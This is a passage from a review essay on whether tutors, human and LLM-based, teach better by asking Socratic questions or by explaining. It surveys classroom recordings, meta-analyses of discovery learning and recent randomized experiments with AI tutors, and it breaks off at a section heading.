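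The fifth, Michael, rarely followed up. He asked a question, heard the answer, said whether it was right and went on. Because his fellow trainees had struggled with the calculus in his practice lesson, he printed hints on every high school student's worksheet, and some of the students disliked them.

By the end of the semester, one trainee had improved markedly and two somewhat. Michael had changed little, and Clara was leaving less room for students' ideas than when she started. Five people in one course can't show how well such training works in general. Nolan's transcripts are more useful for showing when funneling begins. It often began when a trainee couldn't see how to get from the student's idea to the lesson's goal, or was running out of time. The transcripts also show that an observer who hears only the opening question will learn little about the pattern of questioning.

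DeJarnette and colleagues found that short training had mixed results and that explicit work on questioning over many months had better ones. Software might make that longer training cheaper. In *The Role of Automated Post-Rehearsal Feedback on Pre-Service Mathematics Teacher Questioning*, 27 trainees practiced three times in a chat simulator, got automatic feedback after each attempt, and asked more probing questions over time. All of them got the feedback, though, so practice alone could explain the gain.

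In *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues ran a stronger test, a randomized trial with 224 math and science teachers in Utah. All of them recorded lessons on a phone app that reported on their teaching. A randomly chosen group also saw where they had asked focusing questions, as identified by a model trained on labels from the same collection of elementary school lessons. These teachers opened the emails with their results between 53% and 65% of the time and asked 20% more focusing questions than the comparison group. No other teaching practice changed. Feedback can evidently change this habit a little, but this result doesn't show whether students reasoned any better.

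### What ordinary tutors do

A tutor who has an hour with one student has plenty of time to ask for reasons, whereas a teacher with a full class may have to hurry.

Arthur Graesser's group, which later described AutoTutor, studied what tutors do during sessions. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, analyzed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods and 22 in which high school students tutored seventh graders in algebra. The 13 tutors had little experience, which is normal for tutors in schools.

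Tutors asked 80% of the questions, about 100 an hour. Students asked around 26 an hour, far more than in class, where a student asks roughly one question every nine hours. Tutors still ran the sessions, and students raised only 5% of the subtopics in research methods and 10% in algebra, usually after the tutor asked what they were having trouble with.

Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, sorted more than 8,000 questions from these sessions by type. About 45% of the tutors' questions could be answered with yes or no, and about one in six were why, how, what-if or other questions that called for deeper reasoning.

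When tutors asked several questions in a row, the later ones tended to be easier. One tutor asked a student how a researcher could define intelligence in order to measure it and then, before the student could answer, whether everyone agrees on what intelligence is. The student could have answered the second question with one word.

Tutors often supplied part or all of the answer. Sometimes they left a gap for the student to fill, as when one said that a certain experimental design has two or more independent variables "and one" and paused until the student said "dependent variable". More often they simply gave the answer. On questions that called for reasoning, tutors supplied a partly or fully correct answer in their next remark after 81% of students' wrong replies, compared with about 60% of other replies. Tutors openly acknowledged only 24% of errors. When a student called a bar graph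 a histogram, the tutor said, "Allright, or a bar graph," and the student may never have noticed the correction. Overall, the tutors contributed more to the answers than the students did.

Tutors were more patient with vague replies, giving the complete answer immediately only 8% of the time. When the tutor just nodded or said "uh-huh" and waited, the student produced the complete answer 26% of the time. Some students therefore knew more than they had first said, though tutors may have waited longest for those who seemed likely to complete the answer.

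Politeness may explain some of this. Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995) argue in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy* that the rules of polite conversation can get in the way of good tutoring. It is rude to tell people they are wrong or to leave them to struggle in silence.

The tutors were also poor at finding out whether their teaching had worked. At the end of a topic, 92% of their checks were some version of "Do you understand?" Stronger students were more likely to admit that they didn't. Students who went on to earn an A said yes 46% of the time, compared with 62% of the time for B students and 61% for C students. One seventh grader twice told the tutor that word problems were no trouble. The tutor gave the student one anyway, and the student said, "I can't write the equations." *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, by Person, Graesser and colleagues, reports that the quality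 of students' answers was the most reliable guide to what they understood, and the quality of their questions only a marginal one.

Graesser and colleagues looked for the Socratic method, which they describe as asking questions that lead students to discover their own misconceptions, and found it "virtually non-existent" in ordinary tutoring. Yet ordinary tutoring works. Graesser and Person cite a review of 52 studies in which tutored students did about 0.4 standard deviations better than students in conventional classes, and the tutors' amount of training made no significant difference. The success of human tutoring is therefore weak evidence for Socratic tutoring, because most human tutors don't use the Socratic method.

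### Who gets the narrow questions

Recordings are good evidence of what teachers and tutors do, but much weaker evidence that funneling harms learning, because students may already be struggling when they are asked narrow questions. DeJarnette and colleagues describe a study by Nathan and Kim, who ranked a middle school teacher's prompts from asking students to choose between options up to asking them to justify an answer. The teacher used higher-ranked prompts after correct answers and lower-ranked ones after wrong answers.

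Suppose two teachers each ask open questions and narrow them only when a student gets one wrong. If students get 10 questions in 100 wrong in one class and 40 in the other, an observer will count four times as much narrowing in the second class, which will also score lower on the test. The same pattern would appear even if narrowing did no harm or helped students.

Graesser and Person found that in the first half of a research methods course, students who asked their tutors more questions had lower exam scores, with a correlation of −0.56. These students probably asked more because they understood less. Graesser and Person say their study can't show whether any way of questioning causes learning.

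The value-added scores in Alic and colleagues' study are less open to this objection, because they allow for differences between students. But they don't separate the effect of a teacher's questions from the effect of everything else about the teacher. In one study that DeJarnette and colleagues review, trainees who were better at algebra asked more probing questions when they tutored it. These trainees may also explain more clearly and spot errors sooner, so their students could learn more regardless of the questions asked.

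## Experiments on guidance before language models

Experiments can show whether narrow questions hold students back, which recordings of lessons can't. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on guided and unguided teaching since the 1950s.

Only a few of these experiments vary what the tutor asks. The long dispute over discovery learning is about holding back the answer, which is separate from asking questions. A worksheet can hold back the answer and ask nothing beyond the problem itself, and a lecturer can explain a method in full and then ask the class why it works.

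### The case against minimal guidance

Mayer (2004), in *Should There Be a Three-Strikes Rule Against Pure Discovery Learning?*, reviewed three waves of research. In the 1960s, advocates of discovery learning wanted students to find problem-solving rules themselves. In the 1970s, they wanted young children to discover conservation, the idea that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured into a taller glass. In the 1980s, they hoped children would learn programming by exploring LOGO, a simple computer language. Each time, students learned and transferred more with guidance than when they had to discover everything alone. Mayer also distinguished visible activity from thinking. Children can handle materials and talk in groups without encountering the idea the lesson is about, and a student who sits still with a book may be thinking hard.

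In a well-known experiment from the same year, the psychologists David Klahr and Milena Nigam compared two ways for third and fourth graders to learn to run a fair test. The children investigated what makes a ball roll farther off a ramp by changing one thing at a time, such as the steepness, and keeping the rest the same. Of the 52 children who kept designing experiments without feedback, 23% mastered the idea, compared with 77% of the 52 who watched the experimenter set up good and bad tests.

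But this "direct" lesson included many questions. For each test, the experimenter asked the children whether it would let them tell for sure what made the difference, and explained only after they answered. A week later, the few children who had mastered the idea alone judged science-fair posters as well as those who had learned it from the experimenter. The advantage of a direct lesson may also fade. When Dean and Kuhn taught the same strategy to fourth graders over ten weeks and followed them for 17 weeks, the direct lesson gave no lasting advantage over practice alone.

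Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) criticized discovery, inquiry, problem-based and experiential learning together as "minimally guided" methods. They argued that beginners should instead get a full explanation of the concepts and procedures they need.

They define learning as a change in long-term memory, and they argue that anything new has to pass through working memory, which can hold only a little at a time. A beginner trying to solve −4(x − 3) = 20 has to keep in mind the equation, the goal and every move that might help. That leaves little room for noticing why the 12 comes out positive, so the beginner might stumble on x = −2 and be no better at the next equation. A worked example, which is a problem with its full solution written out, removes the search and lets the student attend to the reasoning. Experts don't have this difficulty, because they recognize the type of equation and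 remember what to do.

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, objected to grouping these two methods with minimally guided teaching. In problem-based learning, students work through a realistic case, such as a patient's symptoms, and learn what they need along the way. The three researchers pointed out that both methods include a great deal of scaffolding. Teachers structure the task, question groups about their reasoning and explain things when needed. This help reduces the load on working memory, so cognitive load theory doesn't count against methods that provide it.

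Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) answered that even defenders of problem-based learning now agreed with them about guidance. The remaining question was whether to give students the solution or have them discover it. If some help is good because it relieves working memory, a complete solution should be even better. Designers of Socratic tutors have to reject that inference. They assume that beyond some point, more help is no longer useful because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

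### Averages across many experiments

*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) reports two meta-analyses, which average the effects of many experiments. Together they cover 164 studies.

The larger meta-analysis covered 108 studies in which some students had to discover the material with no guidance or feedback while others got more explicit teaching. The students without guidance scored 0.38 standard deviations (SD) lower, which would put an average one at about the 35th percentile of the explicitly taught group. The gap was 0.16 SD in math, 0.39 in science and 0.95 in verbal and social skills. It was larger when the comparison group studied worked examples (0.63) than when it got direct teaching (0.29).

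The other covered 56 studies in which the discoverers had help. They scored 0.30 SD higher than students taught in other ways, but the result depended heavily on what kind of help they had:

- With guided discovery, meaning scaffolding or regular feedback at each stage, they did 0.50 SD better.
- With elicited explanation, in which they had to explain part of the material to themselves or to the experimenter, they did 0.36 SD better.
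- With generation, in which they had to come up with rules, strategies, images or answers to the experimenter's questions, they did 0.15 SD worse.

The last two results, that coming up with an answer did not help on average but explaining did, are relevant to tutors that ask questions. Alfieri and colleagues suspect that students could often complete the generation tasks without going beyond the information they were given. A student who answers "12" when a tutor asks for −4 times −3 is in a similar position. However, none of these studies sorted questions into funneling and focusing, so the parallel is only suggestive.

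Two comparisons that fit none of the categories come closer to Socratic questioning. In one, both groups got the same questions, but one group had to reach a specific answer before moving on. In the other, some participants discussed in a group why objects balance on a beam, while others explained it to an experimenter who asked further questions to steer them toward the correct explanation. On average, the participants who had to reach the answer or got follow-up questions had a large advantage. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but both suggest that how the questioner responds to a reply matters more than the question.

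The 0.30 average includes comparisons with students who had only a textbook or had to teach themselves, and these students are easy to outperform. Assisted discovery was only 0.06 SD better than worked examples, a gap that chance could easily produce. It did generally beat direct teaching and ready-made explanations, so Alfieri and colleagues conclude that building an explanation is better than receiving one. Results varied across studies far more than chance would produce, and adults gained more than children. In five unpublished studies, the comparison groups did better by 0.54 SD, though four of the five used generation tasks. Students taught by assisted discovery were also slower to respond on tests.

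Lazonder and Harmsen (2016) pooled 72 studies of lessons in which students investigate something themselves, to test whether adding guidance helps and whether the kind matters. They sorted the guidance into six kinds, ranging from mild limits on the task, through prompts and hints, to full explanations. Students with more guidance learned about 0.5 standard deviations more. The kind of guidance affected how well students did during the investigation but made no reliable difference to what they had learned by the end.

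A prompt reminding students to compare two results did about as much for their later knowledge as an explanation of how to compare them. This counts against both the view that explaining is always best and the view that asking questions is. However, some of the six categories contained few studies, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences between them.

### The dispute resumes

In 2022, Lin Zhang, Paul Kirschner, William Cobern and John Sweller accused the people who write science education standards of ignoring controlled experiments, most of which, they said, favor direct instruction. According to The Hechinger Report's *Two groups of scholars revive the debate over inquiry vs direct instruction*, they objected that much of the evidence for inquiry came from classroom studies that had no comparison group and in which inquiry was only one of several changes.

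Thirteen researchers replied in *Let's talk evidence* (De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023), which relied on reviews instead of single experiments. One review included 42 controlled comparisons between lessons with more and less inquiry. The lessons with more inquiry did better in 55% of the comparisons and worse in only one. A review of 72 studies on the fair-test skill that Klahr and Nigam taught found similar gains whether teachers stated the rule (0.58 SD) or didn't (0.65 SD). A randomized comparison of physics lessons, repeated over five years in a two-week summer course with more than 100 participants a year, also found no reliable difference between inquiry and direct instruction.

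De Jong and colleagues also used PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that in 2015 asked students how often they did inquiry activities in science class. Students who reported more of these activities generally scored lower, although scores rose with inquiry up to a point before falling. When Aditomo and Klieme analyzed the activities separately, inquiry with a teacher's guidance was associated with higher scores in all 16 regions where students reported it. The PISA results don't show which method causes more learning, because the amount of inquiry is self-reported and classes that do a lot of it may differ in other ways.

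De Jong and colleagues conclude that direct instruction suits facts and simple procedures, such as calculating the number of atoms in a sample of water, and that inquiry suits ideas students tend to misunderstand, such as why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. They recommend combining the two.

In *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper*, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accepted the average gains reported for inquiry courses but questioned whether inquiry caused them. A new inquiry course usually brings new materials, software and teacher training, and any of these could produce the gain. De Jong's group had argued that comparison classes also have an advantage, because their teachers know the old method well. Sweller and colleagues replied that familiarity might just as easily make teachers complacent, and that only experiments changing one thing at a time can show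 what causes the gain.

This objection is a good one against studies of whole courses but fits the figures from Alfieri and colleagues less well. Most of their studies were small experiments on a single method, often with 10 to 40 people in a group, and assisted discovery still did better than direct teaching.

The reply also narrows the dispute by defining explicit instruction as teaching in which "concepts are fully explained, and procedures are fully modelled" before beginners have to use them. Sweller and colleagues say that this leaves room for a teacher to ask many questions and to require an answer from every student. A tutor that first explained how to multiply out a bracket and then asked "Why is it +12?" would therefore be teaching explicitly. Sweller and colleagues object to a tutor that asks beginners to work out the method before anyone has shown it to them.

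Sweller and colleagues support this with a claim about human evolution. They argue that people get new information either by trying things out or from other people, and that learning from others is so much faster that it makes little sense to deny it to students. This shows that telling is an efficient way to pass on a solution, but not that students can then use the solution on a new problem. Sweller and colleagues themselves say that students must go on to solve problems unaided.

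De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2024) objected in a rejoinder that Sweller's group had simply repeated the claim that direct instruction is superior. By then, both groups accepted that students need some explicit instruction and that help should decrease as they learn, but they still disagreed about the order.

Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 53 studies comparing students who tried to solve problems before a lesson with students who had the lesson first. Trying first was 0.36 SD better on average, but second to fifth graders and students learning general skills did better with the lesson first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) found that explanation should come first when the material is complex. Students get an explanation in either order, so these studies don't support a tutor that only asks questions and never explains.

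### Experiments on the questions themselves

A guided lesson may include hints, diagrams, feedback, a well-chosen task and a teacher's questions. A few experiments can separate the effect of the questions from the rest, which the meta-analyses can't do.

In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues gave eighth graders a text about the heart and blood circulation. Fourteen students were prompted to explain the text to themselves as they read, while ten others read it twice to even out the time. The students who explained did 0.94 SD better, which is a very large effect, though the study was very small. A later computer program that gave similar prompts drew out explanations as useful as those human tutors elicited, even though it couldn't understand them. This makes it likely that students learned more from explaining than from the content of the replies they received.

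Bethany Rittle-Johnson's 2006 experiment is especially useful because it tested the effect of withholding instruction separately from the effect of asking children to explain. Eighty-five children aged 8 to 11 worked on problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, which many children answer by adding all the numbers. Some learned a correct procedure from the experimenter and others had to invent one. Within each group, half also had to explain their reasoning. Instruction and explaining each helped the children learn and remember a correct procedure. Only explaining helped them with new kinds of problems, whether or not they had been taught the procedure. Neither improved their scores on a separate test of the underlying concept.

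A tutor can show students the method and still benefit from asking them why it works. Most Socratic tutors, by contrast, ask questions instead of telling students the method.

#### Tutors who may not explain

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, let tutors work naturally with students who were reading a text about the circulatory system. Like most untrained tutors, the tutors talked more than their students. Students who took a larger part in the conversation scored higher on the test afterward.

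In a second study, the researchers told tutors not to explain anything or say whether an answer was right. They could only prompt students with questions such as "Could you explain that in your own words?" This time the students did most of the talking and read more of the text on their own, but they learned only as much as the students whose tutors had explained freely.

Both sides of the guidance dispute can cite this result. Students learned about as much when their tutors stopped explaining and correcting them, which is surprising if explanations are essential, but the extra talking didn't help them learn more. Chi and colleagues found that students' reading ability limited what they got from the text, so a weak reader whose tutor wouldn't explain had no other source of help. The first study also had only about a dozen pairs, too few to detect a moderate difference between the two styles.

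VanLehn and colleagues (2007) note that in several studies of typed physics tutoring, students who wrote longer replies learned more. This correlation does not mean that getting students to write more would help them learn. Chi and colleagues found the same kind of correlation, but when they made students talk more, the students did not learn more. Students who know more or care more probably also say more.

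#### Socratic against didactic

*A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001) compared the two styles with students learning basic electricity and electronics. Didactic tutors explained the material and then asked questions to check understanding, while Socratic tutors used questions and hints to draw the material out of the student. The students with Socratic tutoring learned more.

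This is probably the experiment of the period closest to the choice that designers of AI tutors face. But it was a small study of one subject, and one good or bad tutor could account for much of the difference. The evidence is encouraging but does not outweigh the equal result from Chi and colleagues.

#### Conversation against reading

Tutors also have an advantage over textbooks because they can say things the book doesn't. In *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) removed this advantage in seven experiments by having every student cover the same physics content, either by talking to a tutor or by studying a text. Students had to reason in words instead of calculating. In one problem, a runner moving at constant speed throws a pumpkin straight up, and the student has to explain where it lands.

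Some students talked or typed with a human tutor. Others used one of two computer tutors that conversed in ordinary language, one of which was a version of AutoTutor. All the tutors followed a pattern that Graesser's group had found in ordinary tutoring sessions. The tutor asks a question, the student answers, the tutor gives brief feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks whether the student understands.

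Whether tutoring was better than reading depended on how well the material matched the students' level. Tutoring was much better when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for people who had. It had no reliable advantage over reading when beginners studied material for beginners, or when more advanced students studied material at their own level.

One explanation is that students who can follow a text can also do the useful thinking alone, while those who can't need someone to fill in the missing steps, which a tutor can identify through conversation. This fits the view that questions help most when a problem is slightly too hard for the student to solve alone. But the tutors in these experiments also explained and corrected, so the advantage can only be attributed to the conversation as a whole.

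#### How fine should the questions be?

In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn compared human tutors with several kinds of computer tutor, sorted by how closely they followed the student's work. If a student expanded −4(x − 3) = 20 to −4x − 12 = 20, an answer-based tutor would respond only to the final answer, while a step-based tutor would mark that line as wrong. A substep-based tutor would ask about the reasoning within the line, for example what −4 times −3 is.

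Many researchers had expected the benefits to keep growing with closer attention, up to 2.0 SD for human tutors. Compared with no tutoring, VanLehn found these average effects:

| Kind of tutor | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based | 0.40 SD |
| Human | 0.79 SD |

The figures come from different sets of studies, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.40 doesn't mean that finer questions harm learning. Direct comparisons of step-based and substep-based tutors found only a small difference. VanLehn called this the interaction plateau. Responding to each step works much better than responding only to the answer, but discussing the reasoning within a step adds little.

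This is evidence against a tutor that turns every line of algebra into three more questions. It is weaker evidence about a tutor that asks one open question about the whole approach, because the substep tutors mostly led students through reasoning that the designers had planned. An LLM can also follow an unexpected reply in a way those programs couldn't, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with LLM tutors.

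### When to help and when to hold back

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who had built tutoring software for algebra and geometry, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of balancing the help a tutor gives against the help it withholds. Help is quick and accurate, but a student can copy it without thinking. A student who has to produce the answer pays more attention and tends to remember it better, but one who can't produce it wastes time and may end up practicing a mistake. Because experiments support both giving and withholding help, they argued that a general rule in favor of either was no use, and that designers need to know when more help starts to hurt.

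Software of this kind is good for experiments because the comparison group also gets a strong tutor. In one set of experiments, high school students using a geometry tutor had to give each step and the rule behind it. They got through fewer problems in the same time than students who gave only the steps, but understood more and did better on transfer problems. In another set, students using a chemistry tutor alternated between worked examples and problems they solved with the tutor's help. They learned as much as students who solved every problem, in less time.

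#### Why the best amount depends on the student

Some simple arithmetic illustrates the dilemma. Let k be the chance that a student can do a step alone, and let h be the share of the step that the tutor does, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Suppose that help raises the chance of success to k + (1 − k)h, and that a success teaches in proportion to the share left to the student, 1 − h. If a failure teaches nothing, the expected learning is

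L = (k + (1 − k)h) × (1 − h)

A beginner with k = 0.2 has L = 0.20 without help. If the tutor does three eighths of the step (h = 0.375), the beginner succeeds half the time and L rises to 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31, its maximum for this student. A stronger student with k = 0.6 has L = 0.60 without help. The same help raises this student's chance of success to 0.75 but lowers L to 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.47. Both students succeed more often with the tutor's help, but only the beginner learns more.

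Under the formula, a student learns nothing from a full worked example (h = 1) or from failing. Sweller's experiments contradict the first assumption, and there is evidence against the second as well.

*Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analyzed about 125 hours of conversation between expert tutors and physics students to find what came just before moments of learning. Students rarely learned anything unless they had reached an impasse, such as getting stuck or noticing a mistake they had made. Without an impasse, the way the tutor explained made little difference. After one, explanations sometimes worked, and different explanations worked for different kinds of knowledge.

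The students weren't assigned to get stuck, so the study can't prove that the impasse caused the learning. But it suggests that a tutor should let a student try first and then explain. A tutor who prevents every mistake with small, easy questions also prevents the impasse, and answering an impasse with another question misses the moment when an explanation is most likely to work.

In the 1970s, the psychologist David Wood and colleagues tested a simple tutoring rule with three- and four-year-olds who were learning to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. When a child failed, the tutor gave more specific help, and when the child succeeded, the tutor gave less. The tutor didn't need to estimate what the child knew, beyond whether the last attempt had worked. Children taught this way later built the pyramid better than children who had only watched demonstrations or only heard instructions. In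 an earlier study, three adults relied almost entirely on showing the child how to do it and then asking the child to copy them, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

#### When explanations stop helping

The best-known evidence on prior knowledge is the expertise reversal effect, which cognitive load researchers have found in many experiments. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others compared worked examples with problem solving for trade apprentices. At first, the apprentices learned more from the worked examples. As they gained experience, the difference shrank, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. An explanation of something a person already knows takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

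How soon the reversal comes depends on the material. Sweller and colleagues use the term element interactivity for the number of things a learner has to consider at the same time. In the dog daycare problem, the student has to relate the perimeter, the gate and the length of fence together, so element interactivity is high for a beginner. Learning the Spanish word for "fence" requires only one connection. Beginners need explanations most when many elements interact. As they learn, they start to treat several elements as one, so a student who needs a problem explained in September can do better without the explanation in November.

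De Jong and colleagues agree that students with little prior knowledge benefit most from guidance, but they argue that it doesn't have to be a full explanation beforehand. They cite studies in which the least prepared students gained more than others from help during an investigation. They also cite Kogan and Laursen (2014), who compared college math courses that used inquiry with courses that used lectures. Students with low earlier grades earned better grades in later courses if they had taken the inquiry version, while the version made no difference to average and strong students. The students weren't randomly assigned to courses, so the weaker students who chose inquiry may have been unusually determined. Still, if beginners always needed the whole method explained first, the low achievers should have done worst in the inquiry courses.

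## Experiments that compare questioning AI tutors with other help

To compare tutors who explain with tutors who ask questions, researchers used to have to hire and train both kinds. With an LLM, they can change the instructions and keep the model, problems and interface the same. Several groups have now run such experiments, but most are small and their results conflict.

### Four ways to respond to a mistake

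Asher and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which produced the conversation about the dog daycare's gate. They recruited 400 US adults, with an average age of 40, from a website for paid research participants. To qualify, people had to fail a question about fencing a field beside a river, where the river side needs no fence. Another 470 people solved it, and the researchers paid them a dollar each and excluded them.

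Everyone who stayed tried three practice problems. One had the gate, one had a yard divided into three sections by two internal fences, and one had a pen whose sides cost different amounts per foot. Chance decided what a participant got after each answer:

- the correct equation only
- the correct equation with a pre-written explanation and a labeled diagram
- the same, plus two or three sentences that the LLM wrote about the participant's own mistake
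- a chat with the Socratic tutor

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that the Socratic tutor would take much longer than the explanations and teach no more. The tutor did take much longer.

The test came at the end of the same session and had five questions. Three were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a garden with one internal fence running each way, which gives 3x + 3y = 1800. A fourth brought back the river problem with a brick wall in place of the river, a type that nobody had practiced. The fifth, the challenge question, was about a greenhouse in the corner of a building, so that two sides need no fence. The x side costs $15 a foot and has an 8-foot gate, the y side costs $5 a foot, and the budget is $900:

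15(x − 8) + 5y = 900

These are the average results:

| | Answer only | General explanation | Personalized explanation | Socratic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions like the practice | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Brick wall question | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Greenhouse question | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| "Prepared me well" (1 to 6) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

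On the three near-transfer questions, which resembled the practice, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. If the tutor had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in 20 (p = .048). The data are consistent with a true benefit of anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.48 SD.

The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the result contradicted their prediction, so they clearly didn't go looking for it. But the average of the two explanation groups includes the group with personalized explanations, which did surprisingly badly. The Socratic group led the general explanation group by 6 points, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group.

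The tutor gave no advantage on the brick wall or the greenhouse. People who had seen only the correct answers had the highest average on the greenhouse question, but none of the differences between groups was reliable. Asher and colleagues count the greenhouse as far transfer, though it is still a problem about a fence. All four groups improved greatly, from an average of 15% on the river to 64% on the brick wall. Some of that rise would probably have happened without practice, because the researchers had picked people who had just got this type of question wrong, and a few of them must have made a careless slip.

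#### What happened in the chats

Participants using the Socratic tutor made 206 errors on their first attempts and, with its help, reached a correct equation after 131 of these (64%). Of the 91 people who made at least one error, 89% corrected at least one with the tutor's help.

Among people who solved the same number of problems on the first try, each corrected error was associated with a score about 0.41 SD higher on the questions similar to the practice problems. Asher and colleagues interpret this as support for their view that a tutor should turn each mistake into a success. The support is weak, because people who learn quickly correct more of their errors and also do better on tests.

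The 64% also doesn't measure how much of the reasoning the participants did themselves. A person can type a correct equation that the tutor has nearly finished, as in the conversation about the gate.

#### What the tutor added besides questions

The tutor explained the equation to everyone in the Socratic group, either when they found it or when they ran out of their six rounds of questions. The experiment therefore compared questions followed by an explanation with an explanation alone, so it can't show how well the questions would have worked by themselves.

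Asher's participants may have stayed in good spirits partly because they never faced more than six rounds of questions per problem. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and often had to step in when it kept asking Socratic questions after the student had lost patience.

The Socratic group also got chances to try again, feedback on each try and a friendly, encouraging tone, while the other groups read their feedback and moved on. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that any of these extras could have produced the gain. They suggest comparing the LLM with questions written in advance for common errors, because a program can let people retry until they are correct without an LLM. Their LLM tutor cost about 12 cents per participant.

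#### How much people thought they had learned

Before the test, participants rated how well the session had prepared them. The Socratic group's ratings were 0.52 SD higher than those of the explanation groups, about twice its lead on the near-transfer questions. The Socratic group also found the session more interesting (0.38 SD) and less frustrating (0.39 SD), and felt it took less effort and caused less emotional strain (0.38 SD), despite spending nearly twice as long on it. The drop in strain was largest among people with the lowest pretest scores, although the researchers had worried that questions would wear them out.

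These ratings suggest that students may be willing to keep practicing, but they are a poor measure of learning. Most Socratic participants had just been told they were right at least once after a mistake, which may have made them feel prepared. The three groups that got some form of explanation, including the Socratic one, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the group that saw only the answers, but they didn't score reliably higher on any part of the test.

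The test followed immediately, so it also can't show what people remembered a week later. A delay might favor the Socratic group, because people tend to remember what they had to produce themselves. It might equally erase a small lead, as it did for the direct lessons on fair tests that Dean and Kuhn followed for 17 weeks.

### The extra six minutes

People usually learn more when they spend longer on something, whatever the method. The Socratic group practiced for about six minutes longer than the others, so its lead could come from the questions, the extra time, or both.

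A rough calculation shows how much the other groups could have done with that time. The explanation groups took about 7 minutes for three problems, or 2.35 minutes each, and finished 6.2 minutes before the Socratic group on average. They could have fitted in

6.2 ÷ 2.35 ≈ 2.6 more problems

Each extra problem would have had to add about 3.5 points (9 ÷ 2.6) to their scores to make up the 9-point gap. That is plausible, since the test mostly covered the practiced skills, and a second gate problem is good preparation for a question about two gates. But someone who can't follow the explanation of one gate problem may get little from reading another.

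Asher and colleagues predict that even with equal time, their tutor would be better for people with many gaps in their knowledge. Their data are of little use for checking this. The tutor's effect on test scores didn't depend on pretest scores, but everyone had failed the pretest question, so there were few strong learners to compare with.

Researchers can keep the comparison fair by giving everyone either the same problems, as Asher and colleagues did, or the same amount of time. Asking questions takes time, which appears as extra minutes in the first design and as unfinished work in the second. A teacher with a 50-minute lesson needs to know how much students learn in that time. But if a student at home would otherwise stop after seven minutes, a tutor that makes 13 minutes feel easier may be useful precisely because it takes longer.

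### Against a chatbot that just answers

The other groups in that experiment read feedback and could not talk to anyone. Four studies have compared a Socratic chatbot with an ordinary one.

#### Facts about nuclear safety

In *MIT Media Lab's Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, Alexandre Clin Deffarges, Nataliya Kosmyna and Pattie Maes compared three systems for learning about nuclear safety protocols, a topic about which their 50 participants knew nothing. Participants watched a video, took a pretest, worked through questions with one of the systems and took another test immediately afterward. The first system was an unrestricted chatbot. The second was a chatbot in what the researchers call the Socratic mode, which gave hints but never the final answer. The third had no conversation and adjusted the difficulty of its questions to the participant's engagement,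 estimated from brain signals recorded by a headband.

People with the unrestricted chatbot gained over 0.8 SD more than either of the other groups. Most of them asked for the answers. People in the Socratic mode first tried to reason from the hints, then gradually gave up. With around 17 people per group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 0.8 SD, but it doesn't favor the hints.

The researchers don't think the unrestricted chatbot produced deeper learning. The test was immediate and mainly factual, so someone who had just read the right answers only needed to remember them for a few minutes. A delayed test might have given different results.

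The choice of topic probably mattered too. People can find their own mistake about a fence by thinking about the fence, but if they have never read how far to stand from a leaking container, they can't work it out, however good the hints are. This fits the view of De Jong's group that direct instruction suits facts.

The headband recorded the most engagement in people using the system that adapted to their brain signals, but they learned less than people using the unrestricted chatbot.

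#### Teenagers in Brussels and Seville

Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, studied 122 teenagers from a school in Brussels and another in Seville. In their main comparison, students did school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot, which guided them with questions, or one that gave direct answers. The students with the Socratic chatbot wrote more and engaged more, but they did not score significantly better on the tests, and more of them found their chatbot unhelpful. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations.

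The same teenagers also guessed the value of the coins in a jar with the help of an AI system's estimate. Half saw only the estimate, and half also saw the steps behind it. The second group guessed more accurately. *EU Policy Lab's When AI meets the classroom* (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, concludes that step-by-step explanations help performance. But the students could see the AI system's estimate while they guessed, so the result may show only that people trust an estimate more when they can see where it came from.

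The lack of a significant difference between the chatbots is weaker evidence than it sounds. When researchers compare two groups of n students each, the difference in average scores typically varies by chance by about √(2/n) SD. With 61 students in each group, that is

√(2/61) ≈ 0.18 SD

A difference has to be at least about 0.36 SD to count as significant in an experiment this size. If the Socratic chatbot really produced a benefit of 0.24 SD, the lead that Asher and colleagues measured, the experiment would detect it only about one time in four. The result still makes a large benefit unlikely.

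#### Ping-pong balls and research questions

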